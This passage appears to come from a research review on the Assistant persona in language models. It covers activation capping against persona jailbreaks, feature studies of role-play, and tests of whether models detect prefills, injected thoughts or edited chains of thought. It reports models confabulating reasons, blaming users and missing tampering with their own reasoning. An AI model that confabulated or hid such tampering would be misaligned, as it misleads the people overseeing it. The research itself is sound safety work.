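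Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. Whenever a token's activations $h$ fall below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis, the method moves them back up to it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the token's position along the axis. If the position is already above $\tau$, nothing changes. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the Assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose these settings by comparing many combinations on the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. In replayed conversations, capped models stopped encouraging the user's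 delusions and treated suicidal remarks as signs of distress.

Later work has found limits to capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that axes computed in other languages only partly align with the English one, so a cap calibrated in English may protect users of other languages less well. *Social Priors* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on different descriptions of AI users. All of them had moved away from the Assistant along the axis, but capping did not affect how strongly they endorsed the social world they were trained on. Movement along the axis can therefore accompany a change in behaviour without causing it.

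Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character may not apply to long agent sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 frontier models from 10 organisations during agentic coding. Some drifted almost immediately, some after tens of steps, and at least one hardly at all. The models mostly changed in tone and in how they presented their identity. Compacting the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reverse these changes.

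### Role-played characters and story characters

An axis gives one number for how Assistant-like a reply is, but does not show what the Assistant and another character have in common. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, whose directions they call features. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, in three settings:

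- In the Assistant setting, the model answered 7,500 emotional messages as itself.
- In the Roleplay setting, it answered 30,000 such messages as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy.
- In the Story setting, it wrote 5,000 stories in which a character expresses an emotion.

Danilov and colleagues recorded features at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". This gave between about 12,000 and 31,000 candidates at the three depths they examined. They first dropped between-turn features that appeared in fewer than 40% of samples and pronoun features that appeared in fewer than 60%, then features that were about equally active in all settings. To exclude features that only detected a prompt's wording, they rephrased the prompts ("You're" for "You are", for example) and kept the between-turn features that stayed active.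 Finally, they steered with each remaining feature and kept those with a consistent effect on the text. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the early, middle and late layers.

A feature counted as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. The table shows how many features each kind of character shared with the Assistant. It also includes results from a repeat of the study on Llama-3.1-8B.

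| Shared with the Assistant | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role-played personas | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemma, story characters | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama, role-played personas | 45 | 27 | 34 |
| Llama, story characters | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of the Assistant and add their own style and subject matter, while story characters lack that core. The second filter had already removed whatever all the settings share, so the low story counts don't show that the network writes stories with entirely different machinery.

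The settings also differ in what the user says. In both Assistant and Roleplay samples, the user expresses a feeling to the model, often in identical words, while in Story samples the user only asks for a story. Some of the shared features may therefore reflect responding to an upset person, regardless of which character responds. One feature that makes Gemma validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and each of the four personas, which is unsurprising because nearly every message is emotional.

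Other features are harder to explain this way. One represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, which is irrelevant to playing a janitor or a dog, yet it was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. Steering with five of the six features that induced the Assistant's typical habits also changed role-played personas but had no effect on story characters. The network seems to represent the Assistant playing a janitor, rather than simply a janitor. Judgements of authorship also suggest that the Assistant has a special role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B appears to use the Assistant as a reference when speaking as a very different character.

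The steering labels depend partly on a language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, which classified whether each feature changed the text. Its classifications matched a human annotator's on 92% of 191 sampled texts. A consistent effect alone is weak evidence, because 72% of random directions at the early layer also passed the steering test. But none of those directions made a character more like the Assistant, so strong steering alone probably doesn't explain that effect. The Llama check used a different model family and separately trained autoencoders, but the same emotional prompts. The results may not hold for ordinary requests or for much larger models.

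### Immersive simulation

Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate speaking as a character from describing one. These features help produce a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature in Gemma's early layer was active in every story but in only 4.3% of Assistant samples. It was also active in nearly all samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in 45% for the teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. Amplifying it made the writing more literary and the characters deeper. Suppressing it often made the text read like an assistant attempting a story, sometimes with an introduction.

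The Assistant occasionally enters this state without a request for fiction. In Gemma, the feature was active in 23% of samples where users expressed stress and 16% of those where they expressed anger. Some of the replies included stage directions or theatrical language. In ten-turn conversations that began with 12 emotional prompts, Gemma entered the state at once, while a similar feature in Llama started at zero and reached the level usual for role-play by the fourth turn. Both features stayed almost inactive after neutral prompts. This could be part of the mechanism behind the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. But the experiment was small, and in three of the emotional conversations Llama kept repeating safety refusals.

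### Two kinds of information about the speaker

A network can represent the Assistant as distinct from other characters and still use the same directions for whoever is currently speaking. The Assistant Axis and the immersive features indicate which character is generating the text, while the slots and emotion directions encode the characters' properties.

Suppose an angry user is talking to a model that is playing a cheerful pirate. During the reply, the model's position on the axis would be far from the Assistant. The present-speaker directions would represent the pirate's cheerfulness, and the other-speaker directions the user's anger. If the user then asked for help with a spreadsheet and the model stopped playing the pirate, its position would move back towards the Assistant. The present-speaker directions would then represent the Assistant's calm, and the other-speaker directions would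 still represent the user's emotion.

At least one network, Qwen3-32B, contains both kinds of information. Bogdan and Lindsey found their slots in it, and Lu and colleagues found the axis in it and in other models. Neither study measured the two together, but they probably interact, because what a user expresses affects which character replies. In Gemma, the immersive feature was active in 2.6% of Assistant samples when the emotion concerned the user, and in 0.8% when it concerned someone else.

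## Can a model tell when it is the one writing?

A model can do this to a limited extent. After post-training, language models tend to be more certain of the next word when they wrote the preceding text, and some can report that someone else supplied the opening of their reply. These two abilities appear to rely on different mechanisms. The network has no record of who wrote the text, so it has to infer this from how well the words fit what it would have written.

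### Entropy and surprise

Output entropy measures how uncertain the network is about the next token, given its probability $p_t(w)$ for each token $w$. Surprise measures how unlikely the network had considered the token $x_t$ that actually came next:

$$H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w)\log p_t(w), \qquad S_t = -\log p_t(x_t).$$

Entropy and surprise are both measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a reply begins "The Romans", and the network gives "were" a probability of 0.7, "lived" 0.2 and "built" 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats, and the three words have surprises of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.22 nats.

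When the network draws the next word from its own prediction, the average surprise equals the entropy of that prediction. In the first example, $0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.80$. When another author chooses the words, the average surprise can differ from the entropy. It is often higher, though it would be lower for an author who always picked the likeliest word. A network that compares surprise with entropy therefore has a clue about whether it wrote the text.

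### Lower entropy on a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey measured output entropy as models read and wrote different kinds of text. Across several model families and sizes, entropy was three to four times lower on on-policy text, which the model itself had generated, than on other text. This difference alone does not show that a model recognises its own writing, because chat models write predictable prose that any reader might find easy to continue.

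A comparison of five models answers that objection. Each model read its own answers and the other models' answers to 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's prose were just the easiest to continue, all five would have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The effect grows with model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It also depends on training. G. and Lindsey tracked it through the training stages of OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations produced the effect only in the Assistant's turn. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer better answers over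 worse ones, extended it to other roles.

This result is strange if the effect depends on a model learning from its own output, because both stages are off-policy, meaning the model learns from text it did not generate during that training. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes the model more confident about Assistant-style text, so the words it writes are less surprising to it, which makes its next predictions more confident still. They have not tested this explanation, and they think reinforcement learning on a model's own output could produce a different kind of recognition from the one they found.

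### How one word changes the next prediction

To see how surprise affects entropy, G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context, added one token, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens from 20 positions in the network's ranking, from the likeliest to fairly unlikely ones. A straight line described the results well:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

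The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, which is zero when a token's surprise equals its expected value under the network's predictions. $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the change in entropy when there is none.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0. In the example about the Romans, the unlikely word "built" would raise the entropy of the next prediction by 37%, and the likely word "were" would lower it by 11%. If $\beta$ were −0.3 instead, "built" would raise it by only 7%, and "were" would lower it by 41%. When the network samples its own words, excess surprise averages zero, so the average change in entropy is $\beta$.

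G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three conditions: the chat model in 20 chat contexts, the chat model reading 50 passages of web text without chat formatting, and the base model reading the same 50 passages. $a$ was similar in all three, while $\beta$ was close to zero in both web conditions but strongly negative in the chat condition. So the response to surprise comes from pretraining, and post-training adds a fall in entropy that occurs in chats even when the text is no less surprising than expected.

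The base model's behaviour fits this account. When it samples words in proportion to their probabilities, its entropy stays roughly level throughout a text. When sampling is skewed towards likely words, the text becomes less surprising than the network predicted, and entropy falls as these words accumulate. So a network can become more certain as it writes even if it was never trained as an assistant.

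G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements at the start of the reply, where a model's predictions may ordinarily be less certain than they are later in the reply. Part of the negative $\beta$ could come from that difference rather than from authorship.

Steering experiments support the idea that surprise changes entropy. G. and Lindsey sorted activations by the surprise of the latest token, averaged each group, and pushed the network's activations towards these averages in layers 0 to 39. Pushing towards high surprise raised output entropy, and towards low surprise lowered it. The network also contains a readable representation of its own entropy, but steering this representation across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The network therefore seems to use its representation of surprise but make little use of its representation of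 entropy.

G. and Lindsey do not know how the representation of surprise changes the next prediction, or what makes $\beta$ negative in chats. They did find that the directions for surprise and entropy differ between web text and the chat model's own Assistant turns. On web text, most of these directions resemble the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. In Assistant turns, their similarities are negative, from −0.06 to −0.38, although most keep the same internal arrangement. The network might therefore process its own text in a separate space, but web text and chat replies also differ in format and subject, so authorship may not be the cause.

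### Checking a reply against a chosen topic

A model can also have expectations about the subject of its reply. G. and Lindsey asked the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-70B open questions, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 attempts at each of eight questions, the chat model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model. It had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

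They then interfered with that choice. For each open question they wrote a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", and used the first few words of the model's answer, "Haggis is", as a prefill after both questions. In all eight subjects, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open question, where it would probably have chosen another topic. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed what it could write about. The model had produced the prefilled words, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain the chat model's higher entropy.

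The same setup shows how Llama detects prefills when asked. A system message told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of prefilling, and give a verdict. While it worked, G. and Lindsey replaced the entries for the user's question in the key-value cache, which stores numbers for each earlier token so that attention can pass information from it to later tokens. They left the words and activations of the answer unchanged.

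| Answer under examination | Question in the cache | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A food the model chose | "Think of a food" | not prefilled |
| A food the model chose | "Describe haggis", swapped in | prefilled |
| Prefill beginning "Haggis is" | "Think of a food" | prefilled |
| Prefill beginning "Haggis is" | "Describe haggis", swapped in | not prefilled |

The swap produced false alarms in all eight subjects, at least at some point in the reply. G. and Lindsey also used it to suppress correct detections in the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered them. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four subjects and 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it just before the model began its analysis, so the model had apparently not reached a verdict while writing and made the comparison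 only when it had to report one.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares the answer with it. But the swap replaces everything the cache holds about the question, including what the user asked for. A model given "Describe haggis" followed by an essay on pizza could call the essay prefilled because it answers the wrong question, without using any intention. The unaltered trials are harder to explain this way, since haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". In those trials the model must at least detect that it would not have picked haggis, but it could work that out from the question again instead of retrieving a stored topic.

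To test whether this check uses the surprise mechanism, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the directions for entropy and surprise and one at right angles to them. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second alone reproduced the full effect. This is good evidence that the check and the surprise mechanism are separate in Llama-3.1-70B, at least for detecting a change of topic. Other clues, such as an odd turn of phrase, might still affect the verdict through surprise.

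### Words the model did not intend

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a single concept instead of replacing the whole question. A user showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", then had the user ask, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically said it was an accident.

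In other trials, Lindsey injected a direction for "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. The model then often said it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting the matching concept after the reply, while the user was asking about the accident, had no similar effect. To decide whether it meant a word, the model therefore draws on activations from before the word appeared.

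It is less certain that these activations hold an intention. The planted concept might have changed how the model represented the sentence's topic, so that "bread" fit when the model checked again. In a related experiment, though, Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence exactly while reporting a concept planted in the activations for that sentence, so planting a concept need not overwrite the text. Lindsey also accepts that consulting a stored intention and working out afresh what the reply would have been lie on a continuum. Of the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the others showed it to some degree.

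Most replications and criticisms concern a companion experiment, in which Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and none of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the best layer in the forced-word experiment was slightly past halfway, so the two abilities may use different mechanisms.

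*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. In their best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms, but both were poor at identifying the concept. "Apple" accounted for 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses, regardless of the concept injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Even in a layer that gave good results, injection also made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Some reports of injected thoughts may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes to odd questions.

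They also tried a prefill, replacing the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with a stray word such as "Bread" before asking about injected thoughts. This never led either model to report an injected thought when there was no injection. When a thought was injected, the stray word helped the models more with naming the concept than with noticing the injection. So the models did not simply read their previous reply and infer an injection from it.

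A model's reports may also understate what its network detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the signal of an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens in the last ones, before the model answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found in another experiment that light fine-tuning raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5%, still without false alarms.

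In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" is true in exactly the same trials as "something is odd". They added trials in which a user message told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. The models still failed to tell the two cases apart when they could also answer that the text had been manipulated. A general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain such results.

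The objection is weaker against the forced-word experiment. General strangeness should make a model more likely to disown a word, but planting the matching concept made Claude more likely to accept the word as its own.

A model may also deny intending a reply because of its content. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question about accidents after prefills had led them to give harmful replies they would normally refuse. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters said this clearly less often than they did for their ordinary replies. Nguyen and colleagues then edited six of the larger models to remove the direction most associated with refusing harmful requests, and the difference almost vanished. The models had mainly been recognising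 replies they should have refused. Removing a random direction also weakened the difference in most cases, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had shown the largest difference of all ten models on the question about accidents. Fine-tuning could improve answers about intention, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. If the models were using a single ability to recognise their own output, their answers should have depended less on which question was asked.

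Models can also be wrong about what they were asked to do. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports that open reasoning models mistook a planted topic for the user's request and sometimes explained the mismatch as the user's mistake.

### Noticing edits to past messages and reasoning

The tests so far used single words, open questions or harmful replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to ordinary conversation. They wrote roughly 1,500 harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text, usually arguing for the option the model had not chosen, into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply. Afterwards they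 asked the model whether the earlier text was its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written. The low detection rates partly reflect how the researchers asked, since a detailed explanation of prefilling and other help raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95%. However, warning models in advance about possible prefills also increased false alarms.

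A model may also return to its own preference without saying that anyone changed the text. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials, and it flagged the insertion but went along with it in 4%. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, it returned to its preference without flagging anything in 12% of trials, and it flagged the insertion but continued in the same direction in 28%.

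Detection and this kind of resistance depend on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but were about as likely as before to follow it. Whether the insertion agreed with the model's preference affected resistance far more than detection. A model that departs from the inserted reasoning may therefore be giving its usual answer without recognizing that the reasoning came from elsewhere.

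In longer transcripts of agents at work, a model could seem to recognize its own writing when it was responding to irrelevant clues. Some models claimed successful attempts to fix software as their own more often than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of these transcripts, including most of its own successes. In one batch, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of who wrote the messages, and removing them changed how often models claimed the text as their own.

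A more controlled test used the same conversations for all models and replaced single assistant turns with text from another source. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one (chance is 0.5). But when Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. So in safety tests that rely on prefills, a model's failure to mention the prefilled text is poor evidence that it cannot detect it.

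Open reasoning models do worse with their own chains of thought (the working they write before an answer). In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the chains and told the models that their chains might have been altered. The models detected changes only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. They often failed to notice even when the entire second half of a chain was deleted or replaced with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

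Napa and colleagues also gave the models reasoning chains by other models, some altered and some intact. The models did not find changes more easily in their own chains, as they should have if they could recognize their own way of reasoning. When told that a chain contained one irrelevant extra step, the models located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on general knowledge questions, but they located a paraphrased or missing step in only a few percent of cases. They seem to detect reasoning that looks wrong, regardless of which model wrote it.

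This is compatible with the entropy results, because a network can become less certain when it reads unfamiliar text and still fail to report this usefully. Nobody measured entropy in these four models while they read the altered chains, so they may also lack the internal signal.

### Simulation, enaction or familiarity

G. and Lindsey interpret their findings as a move from simulation, as the writer janus described it, to enaction, in which the network acts as a character. In pretraining, the network's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, but a chat model's do, so it can benefit from knowing which words are its own and from sticking to a plan. An earlier essay, *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, suggested that a network reading more and more of its own output might notice that it was the one speaking.

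A simpler explanation is that post-training makes a model overconfident about any text in the style of an assistant. Post-training is known to reduce the variety of a model's output, and in OLMo-3 the effect first appeared only in the Assistant's turn. But the five-model comparison counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because each model was most certain about its own answers even though all the answers were in the style of an assistant.

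A model's familiarity with its own style would fit that comparison better. Each model favours certain words and ways of organising an answer, and predicts them confidently when it sees them. The response to surprise already present in the base model would then make it more confident with each familiar word, without the network needing to represent that it wrote the text.

Some of G. and Lindsey's findings favour this view. The effect arises in training on other people's text, where a model gains nothing from recognising its own output. Preference training extends it beyond the Assistant's turn, though a chat model normally acts only in that turn. The effect is strongest when the model speaks as the default Assistant and weaker when a system prompt gives the model another character. The same network writes in both cases, so the effect seems to depend partly on the Assistant's manner and not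 only on the model's authorship.

The prefill experiments are better evidence for enaction. "Haggis is" was equally familiar after both questions, but it disturbed the chat model only when the model had been free to choose another food. Together with Lindsey's results on planted concepts, this suggests that some models compare what they have written with what they were about to write. That comparison requires more than familiarity with a style, although a model might reconstruct its likely choice each time instead of remembering it.

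A more decisive experiment on entropy would match a model's own text with text by another author to which the model assigns the same probability, word for word. If entropy were still lower on the model's own text, familiar wording could not explain the difference. G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models well behind the frontier, so it is also unknown how the effect works in agents, whose own words alternate with web pages, files and program output. Agents also encounter their own earlier work in files or quotations, where they must judge who wrote it without the Assistant's tag.

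## Can a model recognise its own text when it comes back from outside?

Researchers call a model's ability to identify its own writing self-recognition. Many models can tell their own writing from a person's, but they are much worse at telling it from another model's, especially when they see only one text at a time. An agent needs this ability when it opens a file that it may have written in a conversation it can no longer see. It has only the text to go on, and a model can often get the right answer from the text without knowing anything about itself.

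### The tests and their shortcuts

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used a pairwise choice test. They gave each model a news article and two summaries, one of which the model had written earlier, and asked which was its own. They asked each question twice with the order reversed, because models tend to favour an option based on its position. In single-text judgement, the model sees one summary and answers yes or no. Laine and colleagues (2024) used a continuation test, in which the model continues the opening of a human-written text and later has to tell its own continuation from the original.

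Suppose the article reports a flood. The model summarised it as "Severe flooding in the north has killed one man and forced hundreds from their homes, prompting calls for stronger defences," and a journalist wrote "A man has died after a river burst its banks." The model could use a shortcut to pass each test.

| Test | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Choose between the two summaries | Pick the longer or better one |
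| Single text | Say whether it wrote the first summary | Say yes to anything that sounds like a chatbot |
| Continuation | Tell its own next paragraph of the article from the journalist's | Reject the published paragraph because it is familiar from training |

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the continuation test to measure whether a model recognises its own traces without remembering the conversation. Passing does not prove that it does, because a model can also pass by rejecting whatever a person wrote.

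Scores on single texts also depend on how researchers define success. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) counted a success whenever the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after someone else's. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 4% after its own text and 2% after the other would succeed, even though it would deny writing either.

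### Early results

Panickssery and colleagues showed models pairs of summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person, and asked which was their own. GPT-4 chose correctly 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50% overall. All three did best when the other summary was written by a person, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models saw one text at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own to any real degree, and it rarely identified any text as its own. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The paper uses "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged a text, which does not require the model to have any representation of itself.

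Laine and colleagues also found recognition above chance in several larger models, though not in the small Llama-2-7b-chat.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, came to a different conclusion with a test based on banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to reveal which model had written them. Each model then answered a selection of these questions without knowing the purpose, and later had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five options. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time.

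Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a noisy score and picks the highest. Other models' answers score 0 on average and its own score $X$. With two answers and noise of variance 1, the probability that it picks its own is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with no self-recognition has $X = 0$ and scores 50%. Applied to this one pair of models, GPT-3.5's 30% gives $X \approx -0.74$. A negative value is not what ignorance would produce. GPT-3.5 could tell the two kinds of answer apart, and it claimed the wrong one.

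The models probably chose answers by quality. Weaker models tended to choose stronger models' answers, in an order that resembled public leaderboards, apart from GPT-4. The pattern was similar when Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Some models did recognise their own answers to particular questions more than 90% of the time, but often because those answers had a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

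### Why newer studies disagree

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Know Thyself?* that ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally failed to recognise their own text. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. When asked to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models usually said no. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no.

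To name itself as the author of a text, a model must know what it is called as well as recognise its own style. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name, and GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in half of its trials. The models' reasoning also linked good writing to a few famous brands. GPT-5 once attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y". Some refusals to claim a text may reflect caution, since GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim authorship without being certain. Listing the ten possible authors in advance barely helped, so unclear instructions explain little of the failure.

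*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) best explains the conflicting results. It tested 21 models from seven developers on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, varying the test while keeping the texts the same. When models had to pick their own text from a pair, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of text, while Llama 3.1 8B fell below chance on several. When they judged a single text, most models scored close to 50%.

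To separate recognition from quality, they used each model's Elo rating, a score based on people's votes between pairs of answers on a public leaderboard. They fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta\,(E_{\text{judge}} - E_{\text{writer}}),$$

where $E$ is a model's rating, $\beta$ is the effect of the gap in ratings, and $\alpha$ is the judge's expected accuracy against an equally rated writer. In pairwise choice, with both texts in a user message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge outranked the writer. Models therefore do tend to claim the better text. But the average $\alpha$ was 0.60, and it was above 0.5 for 21 of 23 configurations (some models ran both with and without reasoning). Quality as people rate it cannot explain that remainder.

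| Model | $\alpha$, pairwise choice | $\alpha$, single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Even an $\alpha$ above 0.5 does not prove that a model recognises its own text, because the model may rate its own style higher than human voters do. In pairwise choice, the models that most often claimed their own texts also most often judged them better ($R^2$ of 0.61 to 0.89). St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or correctness.

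Most earlier tests placed the texts in a user message. When St. Amand and colleagues put them in assistant messages instead, pairwise recognition improved in the two Claude models they tested this way, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's $\alpha$ rising from 0.54 to 0.69. Both texts had the Assistant's tag, so the tag could not show which one the model had written. With a single text, the tag could affect the answer, because Li and colleagues found that some open models claim any message with that tag. A model that did this would score only 50% in the single-text test, since others wrote half of the texts, and all the models stayed within 0.05 of chance.

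When models had to pick their own text from a pair, higher-rated models did better on every kind of text. Part of their advantage comes from the preference for quality. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so today's models may recognise more of their own text.

### A "self" direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the mechanism behind self-recognition in one small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model at first seemed able to tell its own texts from those of people and other models. But its texts were usually longer, and after the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it mostly lost the ability to tell its texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts. Shown one text at a time, it was right 57% to 66% of the time on three of four datasets and at chance on the fourth. The base model was at chance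 on all four.

They then took 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that it had judged correctly and confidently. They asked about these again as multiple-choice questions with varied wording, and kept the 290 pairs on which it was right about both texts. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{self}} - \bar h_{\text{other}},$$

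measured at the last token before the answer. From this they removed whatever lay along the directions for merely answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", and "I" or "he".

Adding the direction at layers 14 to 16 of 32 could make the model claim to have written every text in a test set, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them, regardless of who had. The unsteered model credited a newspaper passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but the steered model said it had written the passage itself. Adding the direction at layer 16 did not make the model say yes to an unrelated question about people's names. Subtracting it strongly did have a modest effect on the answers to that question, so the direction may also carry some general negation.

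Removing the direction reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which is good evidence that the model normally uses it. When Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only at the tokens of the text being judged, and not at the answer position, the model's judgement also changed. In pairwise choice, this "colouring" could make the model switch from one text to the other. The direction therefore affects how the model reads a text as well as what it answers.

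None of this made the model more accurate. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. The direction therefore seems to measure largely how much a text resembles a chat assistant's output.

The base model failed even though its early-layer activations also lay further along this direction for model-written texts than for human ones. Their position along it had no relation to the model's answers. In the chat model, position and answers became linked around layers 14 to 16, but only when the input contained role tags. Both models also used length as a clue, but the base model took the longer texts for someone else's, when they were usually its own.

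Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned to recognise its own style from seeing its own outputs in post-training. But fine-tuning also uses much text by people and other models, so post-training may only teach a model how the Assistant writes and that "you" in a question means the Assistant. A base model has no default character for "you" to refer to.

### Information that models do not report

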